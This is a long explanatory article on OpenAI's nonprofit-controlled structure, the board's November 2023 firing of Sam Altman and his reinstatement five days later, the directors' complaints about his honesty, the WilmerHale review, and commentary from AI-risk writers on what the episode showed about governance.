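# What Sam Altman's Firing and the 2024 Safety Departures Showed About OpenAI's Founding Design

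## OpenAI's nonprofit design and how it stood in 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a charity, so that its work on artificial intelligence would serve humanity and not investors. In 2019 the charity created a company under its control that could take investors' money. That arrangement was still in place in November 2023, when the charity's board fired Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within five days. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI much smarter than people under human direction, and researchers left, some publicly criticising the company. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.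 OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the charity still appoints that company's directors.

Some observers conclude from Altman's firing and the 2024 safety departures that a charity could never have governed a business like OpenAI. Others think the arrangement could have worked, but that OpenAI's leaders gave it up or the 2023 board used it badly. Choosing between these views requires some knowledge of OpenAI's legal structure and of who could make a lawful board decision fail.

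### What a charity board is

Shareholders own an ordinary American corporation. They elect its directors and can remove or sue them. A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to a mission and typically choose their own successors. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) describe the result at OpenAI: "no one controls the board but the board itself".

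Directors of a charity still have legal duties. A management scholar writing for Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University, lists duties of obedience (serving the mission), care (deciding with due diligence) and loyalty (avoiding conflicts of interest or dealing with them openly). State attorneys general can enforce these duties on the public's behalf. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, stresses that for OpenAI this means the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But an attorney general supervises a board less closely than a shareholder with money at stake would, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that nonprofits may have a severe accountability problem. The nonprofit form is attractive because a board that investors cannot vote out is free to turn down a profitable deal, but investors also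 cannot remove that board for bad decisions.

### What the founders promised in 2015

OpenAI announced itself on December 11, 2015, describing its goal as advancing AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, would share any patents with the world, and would collaborate freely with other institutions.

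The case for a nonprofit was roughly that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that it could do enormous damage if built or used wrongly. When it came within reach, at least one leading laboratory should therefore be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, which a company answerable to shareholders might not be able to do.

OpenAI's founders had Google in mind. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a 2015 message that Not for Private Gain reproduces, Altman argued that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so someone other than Google should develop it first. Before OpenAI existed, he had already suggested a structure in which the technology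 would belong to the world through a nonprofit while the staff got "startup-like compensation".

This argument rests on two claims. The first is that a charity has no investors to please. The second is that a laboratory with good motives must also be at the front of the field, or those motives won't matter much. The second claim turned out to be the expensive one to act on. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, made that claim explicit and stated that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

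OpenAI's founding legal papers committed it much more firmly to using its assets for charity than to openness. The papers are included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity filed with California's attorney general. Under the Delaware certificate of December 2015, OpenAI had no stock, and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. No income or assets could go to the benefit of any director, officer or private person, and if the charity dissolved, whatever remained had to pass to another charity or to a government. But the certificate required OpenAI only to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable", so critics who treat the end of open publication as a breach of the founding legal design are reading more into it than the lawyers wrote.

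Backers including Altman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, according to OpenAI, but the charity raised only $130.5 million from donors, by the count in *Not for Private Gain*. Musk left the board in February 2018. Allyn (2023), in *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*, recounts that his departure ended the prospect of more money from him just as OpenAI's leaders were realising how much computing power they would need.

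### What changed in 2019 and what did not

OpenAI's nonprofit continued to exist, with its board, after it gained a subsidiary. Critics often confuse this design with one in which the nonprofit gives up its nonprofit status, and they have done so from the first day. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) reported that OpenAI would "cease being a nonprofit", and TechCrunch called it "the former nonprofit". The confusion probably arose because most of the staff moved into the subsidiary.

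The new entity was a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. The nonprofit was the general partner, which runs the business, and investors and employees were limited partners, who have a financial stake but little say. OpenAI (2019) said that it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and talent in the coming years, and that no existing legal form suited it. It called its solution a "capped-profit" company.

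OpenAI capped each investor's return at a multiple of the sum they put in. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, but OpenAI negotiated it separately with each partner and expected to set it lower in later rounds. Everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, if a $10 million investment generated $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. Below the cap, an investor had the same reason to want growth as an investor in any other start-up, so the cap did very little to limit ordinary commercial pressure.

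Under the governance rules, investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership at any time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

| | Nonprofit of 2015 | Arrangement of 2019 |
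|---|---|---|
| Mission | Benefit humanity as a whole | The same, as set out in the Charter |
| Final say | The nonprofit's directors | The same board, now also over the company |
| Rules for the board | Bylaws of January 2016 | The nonprofit's bylaws, open to amendment by its directors |
| Investors | None | Yes, with capped returns |
| Employees' stake | None | Start-up-style equity, also capped |
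| Main outside dependence | Donors | Microsoft, for capital and computing |

The changes in the last two rows of the table affected the board's position most. An early version of OpenAI's *Mission* page described its staff of 60 as working regardless of "the opportunities for selfish gain". After 2019, employees held a financial stake that would lose value if the board slowed the company down. Microsoft invested in 2019, 2021 and January 2023, bringing its commitment to $13 billion, but got no seat on the board.

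### How directors could remove one another

OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws made the directors the charity's only "members", so the same people could act either as directors or as members, under different rules.

When the directors acted as the board, they had to hold a meeting unless all of them consented in writing, and every director had to get at least 48 hours' notice if it was given by telephone or electronically. When they acted as members, a majority could make a decision by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice. The members could remove a director "with or without cause", so on a board of six, four people could remove a colleague by signing a consent and tell that person only afterwards.

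The board could dismiss an officer, such as the chief executive, only with notice or by unanimous agreement. But a majority could first remove any dissenting directors, and those who remained could then dismiss the officer unanimously, without notice.

The removal rule may have changed by November 2023. The directors could amend the bylaws and presumably did, since the 2016 text allowed at most seven directors and there were eight by March 2019. Still, the rule is consistent with what happened that November, when Brockman, the board's chair, did not know the board was meeting to fire Altman.

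### The chain of control and the six directors

By 2023, several layers separated the board from the product, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes. The board governed OpenAI, Inc., the charity. The charity wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A separate holding company pooled the stakes of the charity, the employees and the investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company that had succeeded the original partnership. Microsoft held a minority economic interest, which Digital Planet put at 49%. Fortune (2023) reviewed a structure map from late 2022 that instead placed Microsoft among the holding company's owners, but it too gave the nonprofit full governance rights. The board's authority over the operating company was separate from investors' ownership of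 it, so a larger stake didn't give anyone a vote on who ran it.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) presented OpenAI's nonprofit structure as a strength. He told senators that the nonprofit fully controlled the subsidiary and had humanity as its principal beneficiary, that Microsoft had no board seat, and that any AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. He also said the board "remains majority independent".

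That majority was thin and did not last the year. In March 2019 the board had consisted of three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. Karnofsky, whose seat had come with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, left in 2021. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, joined that year. Hoffman and Zilis left in early 2023, and Hurd left in the middle of the year to run for president. Departing directors often cited conflicts of interest, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Such conflicts are likely when a charity recruits its directors from the small group of people who invest in AI.

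Nobody filled the empty seats. In November 2023 six directors remained:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president of the company and chair of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner

Three of the six directors drew a salary from the company they were supposed to oversee, which the scholar at Digital Planet points out is a conflict of interest by the usual nonprofit standards. The even split was also awkward because electing or removing a director required a majority. If employees and outsiders voted as blocs, neither side could do either. If one director switched sides, the side that gained the vote could remake the board of a company reportedly valued at $80 billion.

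### Legal control and effective control

The board had almost complete legal control of OpenAI, meaning the right to make decisions. But no corporate document can confer effective control, which is the ability to make a decision hold when staff, investors and partners resist it.

Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, described the gap between formal and practical power over OpenAI while the crisis was still going on. Investors could not vote directors out, but they could withhold future funding, depending on the terms of their deals, and Microsoft could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that investors technically had little say in the governance, "but they have a lot to say because they provide the capital". Employees could also leave and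 take much of the company's value with them. The consumer group Public Citizen later raised the same distinction with California's attorney general, asking whether the nonprofit had come under the effective control of its own subsidiary.

Few of OpenAI's investors seem to have worried about any of this before the firing. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* recalls that on November 10, 2023, a week beforehand, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited OpenAI's nonprofit status as a reason to trust it more than Meta, a company controlled by one man.

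### Three explanations and the evidence for each

**Unworkable from the start** is the view that no board, however skilled, could have used its legal control against the people who supplied the money, computers and labour, at least while OpenAI tried to stay at the front of the field. Evidence for this view would be pressure that any board would have faced, such as the shortfall in donations. OpenAI (2024) also argued that investors would want conventional equity in return for capital on the scale it now needed, but it was arguing for a change it wanted, and investors had already put in billions under the cap. McDonnell and Rozenshtein challenge the general claim by pointing to companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in Denmark. Most studies find that these companies do about as well financially as ordinary firms, often with somewhat less risk. However, few of them can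 have depended on one investor for both capital and computers, which limits the comparison.

**Workable but abandoned** means that the safeguards could bind, but OpenAI's leaders dismantled them when they became inconvenient. Evidence for this would be a working safeguard that someone chose to remove when other options were open. Changes of wording are the weakest form of such evidence, and decisions about staff, product launches and board seats are better. According to an article from The Fletcher School, the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings lost both "safely" and the phrase about being "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors. The copy of the founding announcement that Conn (2015) posted on the day, in *OpenAI Announced*, called for AI to be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". These changes are suggestive,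 but the Charter was already using a mission statement without "safely" in 2018, before anyone had invested in OpenAI.

One view is that the design was workable but the people who held power in 2023 used it badly. Mistakes that a different board could have avoided under the same rules support this view, such as leaving seats empty for months or acting before it had a case it could explain to employees and to Microsoft.

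All three explanations account equally well for the firing's failure, so the failure alone does not show which is right. A more useful test is whether a full board with a documented case and a second supplier of computing power would also have lost. If so, the design was at fault. If not, the fault lies with whoever let the real board become so weak. The answer may also differ between the two designs. The 2015 charity ran short of money but had no investors to overrule it, while the 2019 arrangement solved the money problem by bringing in investors who could overrule the charity.

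## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again and three of the four had given up their seats. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and the law firm that later reviewed the episode agreed, so these five days are the best evidence of how much power that right gave them in practice. The evidence is imperfect because the directors also made mistakes that had little to do with OpenAI's structure.

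### The five days

The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They may have decided to fire Altman a day before they announced it. According to an unofficial copy of a Verge report, all four signed a document on November 16. That would fit the 2016 bylaws, which let a majority act by written consent.

On Friday Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to go to the Formula 1 Grand Prix, when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. Altman asked how he could help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Brockman, the board's chair, got the news on a second call within half an hour. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists two surprise meetings, one to remove Altman and another, minutes later, to remove Brockman from the board. The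 directors wanted Brockman to stay on as an employee.

OpenAI (2023) announced that the board, after a "deliberative review process", had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no other reason and no examples. OpenAI named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said it anticipated a "seamless transition". Within hours, Brockman resigned, along with the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and two other researchers. Microsoft had received almost no warning. An internal memo that Axios obtained then ruled out "malfeasance", which left employees with no idea what Altman was accused of being dishonest about.

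Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile". The phrase comes from an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Altman recalled telling his helpers to relax about the outcome, but he also told the reporters that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for his return. The Verge reported that the directors agreed in principle on Saturday to resign and take him back, but let a deadline pass.

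On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, two days into the job, was trying to rehire them. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new AI research team, and was ready to hire other OpenAI employees.

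On Monday, November 20, almost the entire staff signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. Fortune counted more than 700 signatures that day from a staff of roughly 750. The final count is usually given as 745 out of 770. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever, who three days earlier had told Altman he was fired, also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions.

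The two sides reached a deal on the night of November 21 to 22. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board* notes that D'Angelo reportedly played a major role in the negotiations. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman regained their jobs but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

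### Counting the votes

The board had six members, so removing Altman required four votes. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner needed Sutskever's vote, because the three of them were one short and neither Altman nor Brockman was going to join them.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He testified on October 1, 2025, in Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever said that "planning" was the wrong word because removing Altman had not been feasible, and that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

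That board resulted from resignations. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz starts from nine directors and counts five on Altman's side, not counting Sutskever (presumably Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd). The table combines his count with Loeber's dates, on the assumption that a bare majority still decided everything, as it did under the 2016 bylaws.

| Board in 2023 | Directors | Majority | Altman's side with Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner with Sutskever |
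|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| After Hoffman left | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| After Zilis left, March 23 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After Hurd left, July 13 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| If Toner had then left | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On these numbers, Sutskever and the three outside directors could have fired Altman from late March. Until Hurd left in July, Altman's side could still have elected a new ally with Sutskever's support. After that, even with him, they had only three of six votes, too few to elect anyone. Real loyalties were less fixed than this count suggests. Zilis, for example, testified in 2026 that she had raised concerns about Altman on "a couple" of occasions, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

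The last row shows why Toner's seat mattered. If she had gone, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had enough votes to fire Altman. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would also have had a majority, and could have elected one friendly director and then more. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this argument as the crisis ended, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, and added that it was why the directors "had been unable to agree on replacement board members all this time". Mowshowitz thinks that Altman blundered by letting three allies leave without replacing them. Both can be right, because Altman had until July to avoid the blunder, and the deadlock that Gwern describes began after that.

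Altman could not remove Toner with three votes either. He needed a fourth vote or her resignation. In October 2023 Toner had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's. The paper angered Altman, and according to Toner, he "started lying to other board members" to push her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

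The journalist Keach Hagey gave the details in a Wall Street Journal article of March 2025, adapted from the book she published that year. According to her account, which Mowshowitz summarises, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but McCauley had not said this. Sutskever testified that he found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported Toner's removal. With Sutskever's vote, Altman had three, and McCauley's would have been the fourth, giving him a majority. If Hagey is right, Altman was telling Sutskever, the swing voter, that a majority existed when it did not, and this seems to have backfired badly once the directors compared what they had been told.

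### The complaints about honesty and management

The board never added to its one-sentence explanation during the crisis. The details came out over the next two and a half years in Toner's May 2024 interview, Hagey's 2025 article and book, Sutskever's deposition (made public in November 2025), the April 2026 New Yorker article, and testimony that spring at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. These accounts agree closely, but they are not fully independent, because much of the evidence came from Murati, who passed it to Sutskever, who passed it to the other directors.

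The complaint that depends least on Murati is that Altman kept information from the board. Toner said in May 2024 that for years he had been "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company", and sometimes "outright lying to the board". Her best-known example was the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT, which she said the board "learned about" on Twitter. She gave a slightly different account under oath, saying she first became aware of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Zilis, who was on the board at the time and had no part in the firing, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". She is hardly neutral, as she works for one of Musk's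 companies and is the mother of four of his children, but nobody seems to dispute that the board was not told in advance.

Altman also personally owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had not told the board. He said the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons. The directors also discovered that, when he became chief executive, he had agreed to step down if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. Farrow and Marantz describe this as appointing a "shadow board". All three men confirmed the pact to them, but Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed their description of it.

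The complaints from inside the company were about how Altman treated his executives. Murati told the board that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. According to Hagey, when Murati criticised Altman's management, he began bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she said she would not share her criticism with the board. Altman had also promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could set the direction of research, and the company lost months of work as a result. At that point, Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman.

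At the trial, jurors watched Murati's recorded testimony. She said her concern was that Altman would tell one person one thing and somebody else "completely the opposite". When asked whether Altman had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and replied "not always", according to a reporter's post in Futurism's *Under Oath*.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This type of case is hard to explain in a press release. It is also hard for an outsider to check, because each incident is small and the charge depends on how many there were.

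### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever set out the charge most fully in a 52-page memo. He wrote it after talking to the three outside directors about Altman, when one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. The first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, in an email set to disappear once read, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman. Farrow and Marantz describe a dossier of roughly 70 pages about both men, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The 52 pages and the 70 pages probably include some of the same documents.

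OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with Sutskever at the deposition, and his answers showed that he had not checked some of its claims. Most or all of the screenshots were from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated a story from Murati that Brockman's previous employer had in effect fired him, without asking about that either. He suggested several people for the directors to interview, but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. When asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo himself, he said that it had not occurred to him.

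"I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

But he confirmed the accusation at the trial in May 2026, even though he had strong financial reasons to be vague about the chief executive's honesty. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

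Farrow and Marantz also read notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and went on to run Anthropic. Amodei had independently reached a similar view of Altman, but the reporters found no "smoking gun" in either collection. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their summary, "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

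### Where AI safety came in

Many people first thought the board had fired Altman because it was frightened of something OpenAI had built. On November 22, 2023, news reports linked the firing to Q*, an internal project on mathematical reasoning. The New York Times had reported that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing products to market too quickly. During the crisis, Shear denied that the board had fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and Toner later rejected the idea that a technical advance had scared the directors.

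Safety did come up in three of the incidents on the board's list. All three involved a joint safety board that reviewed models before release:

- Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Toner checked and found that it had approved one.
- Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval. Altman spent hours briefing the directors and did not mention it. McCauley found out when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach".
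- Altman told Murati that the legal department had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review. The head lawyer, Jason Kwon, denied having said so.

The third incident appears to have been exaggerated in later accounts. Musk's lawyer asked an expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review, and Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct. But Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the review had taken place. Murati testified, according to an unofficial copy of another Verge report, that Kwon's and Altman's statements were "not the same thing" and that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board. If she was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, as seems likely, then the review happened and the remaining issue is a false statement about whether it was necessary.

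In each of these incidents, the directors complained that they could not find out from Altman whether the company had followed its own safety procedures. They did not conclude that any product was too dangerous to sell. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt their oversight at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

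The directors fired Altman over doubts about his honesty, which they thought mattered so much because of safety. An ordinary company's board could have fired a chief executive on the same facts. The firing was therefore a weaker test of OpenAI's founding design than many people assume, because the directors asked staff and investors only to accept a new chief executive, which should have been easier than giving up a profitable product for humanity's sake.

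### Altman's answers and the WilmerHale review

Altman denies being dishonest. When a lawyer for Musk asked him at the trial about his former colleagues' testimony, he said he disagreed with it. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. He has said he does not remember many of the specific incidents. People on a call shortly after the firing told Farrow and Marantz that when the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality." He does not recall saying this.

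The official account of the firing came from the investigation Altman had agreed to. On December 8, 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024.

The summary is more favorable to the old board than the board's reputation would suggest. WilmerHale found that the statement of November 17 accurately described the directors' decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion". They fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, it found, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. But it also found that they had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later agreed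 that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

The most important finding for Altman was that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means only that the board was not obliged to fire him, an easy standard to meet because directors are almost never obliged to fire a chief executive. The board could still have been right to fire him, and the complaints could still be true. The summary does not address whether Altman lied about any of the incidents described above. The new board went further than its lawyers and expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman. It gave Altman his seat back, elected three more directors (Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo), set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy.

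No written report of the investigation has been released. Farrow and Marantz found that this shocked many current and former employees. Altman told them he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Mowshowitz reads their article as showing that the inquiry looked narrowly for possible crimes, but according to OpenAI's summary it also covered management and governance issues. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without a report. Some directors told Farrow and Marantz that another investigation might be needed.

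### Why the decision did not hold

The most obvious pressure on employees was money. Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would let employees sell some of their equity. The Information reported that Altman's removal put the sale at risk. The sale went ahead after he returned. Nobody knows how many of the 745 employees who signed did so because of the sale, but it gave employees a large and immediate reason to want his removal reversed. They had this reason only because the 2019 arrangement gave them equity.

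Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to resign believable. Hundreds of people rarely resign together because most would have nowhere to go, but these employees could move to a partner that already owned the computers they worked on. The offer also weakened the board's case for holding firm, even by the charity's own standards, since the likely result was the same researchers building the same technology inside an ordinary listed company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she had signed the letter only because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety.

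Signing the letter therefore did not necessarily show trust in Altman. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Sutskever signed it to stop the company from being destroyed, and he testified that he was not worried about his equity. Toner has said that employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Some employees were surely loyal to him as well, since Brockman and Pachocki resigned on the first day, before anyone had made them an offer.

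The directors could have let OpenAI collapse. At a meeting after the firing, the executives told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her position is defensible, because the directors of a charity like OpenAI owed their duty to humanity and not to the company. Letting the company collapse would also have been one of the clearest possible uses of nonprofit control. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but he "definitely" did not agree that week. Without his support, the other three directors were trying to run a company whose staff had told them to resign.

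On the weekend after the firing, the directors held a call with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The directors' turn to a competitor so soon after the firing suggests that they had no plan for a revolt. WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilise the company, and Sutskever had thought that the employees would not "feel strongly either way".

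The board's silence made all of this worse because it gave employees nothing to weigh against what they were hearing from the other side. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say "There's been an evil coup." Mowshowitz, following Hagey, says the board stayed silent to protect Murati, since any detailed account would have exposed her as the main source. He also points out that this cannot explain why the directors did not tell Murati herself. They made her interim chief executive without giving her their reasons, and she spent the weekend pressing them for a fuller justification and then working to bring Altman back.

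Murati's position is the main reason to doubt that a franker board would have won. She knew the evidence better than anyone, having supplied most of it, and she still wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Toner said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not realise that she was the wind, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on Murati's appearance at a conference in June 2026. Murati told the conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Toner's account implies that the directors lost because they failed to secure Murati's support before they voted. But if Murati is right, even a person who believed the charges had to choose between Altman and no company at all, and better public relations would not have changed that choice.

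## What AI-risk writers concluded from the failed firing

AI-risk writers are researchers and commentators who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and judge AI companies accordingly. Some of them had trusted OpenAI more than its rivals because a charity's board could overrule its chief executive. When Altman returned five days after his firing, they disagreed about whether the board had lacked effective control all along or had wasted it. Most of their arguments date from the last two weeks of November 2023, before outsiders knew the directors' reasons, and some have held up much better than others.

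### A board with only one move

On November 22, Mowshowitz argued that the board had less power than it appeared to. OpenAI's directors answered to nobody, but their role was to supervise, and in practice they could only hire or fire the chief executive and choose who sat on the board. Firing a chief executive can wreck an organisation, and a chief executive who knows this can make his removal more damaging or bet that the directors won't dare. In every serious disagreement, the board therefore had to give way or risk the company.

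On paper, the board had at least one power besides firing Altman, which was its authority under the Charter to halt OpenAI's work on AGI. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts that a journalist once asked Toner whether she would really use that authority, and she demurred. Somebody would have had to carry out such an order, and if Altman refused or stalled, the directors would have been back to firing him.

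Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI-risk writers post, were not convinced. One of them pointed out that four directors who could fire Altman could also have done a number of less drastic things:

- remove Altman or Brockman from the board but leave them in their jobs
- elect more directors who shared the majority's concerns
- change how OpenAI chose its directors
- defend Toner's paper in public and ask Altman for a plan to catch up with Anthropic on safety
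- ask for changes to pay arrangements that rewarded speed over safety

This reader was probably right about the law, since a majority of the board could elect and remove directors. Another reader answered that none of these steps would have stopped Altman from trying again. He would still have run the company, and the directors expected him to take over the board eventually, even if not that week.

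The directors did try one of the milder options on Brockman, removing him from the board but letting him keep his job, and he resigned. His reaction gives some idea of how Altman might have responded to a demotion, but it is weak evidence because the directors had just fired Altman.

The directors' later statements make Mowshowitz's argument more convincing. A safety plan or a reporting rule is useful only if the board can find out whether the chief executive is following it, and these directors had decided that they could not rely on Altman to tell them. A board with its own staff, or with an auditor who reported to it directly, would have had options other than firing him. So the argument counts heavily against a small, part-time board that got most of its information from the person it was supervising, but much less against nonprofit control in general.

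### The safeguard Altman had advertised

Altman spent much of 2023 telling governments and journalists that AI could be extremely dangerous, and he offered OpenAI's structure as part of the answer. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June. In the Wired article *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, Guest and Meaker (2023) pair that remark with a reply from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

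Ord argues that Altman had given the public a specific reason to trust OpenAI, which was that other people could remove him. Those people lawfully tried and failed, so Ord concludes that the reason was no good. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, had made a similar point while the negotiations were still going on. Fortune (2023) reported that, whatever the directors' reasons, he thought it a bad sign if others could overpower them so easily. Even Altman conceded afterwards that "clearly our governance structure had a problem", in an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Altman Returns*.

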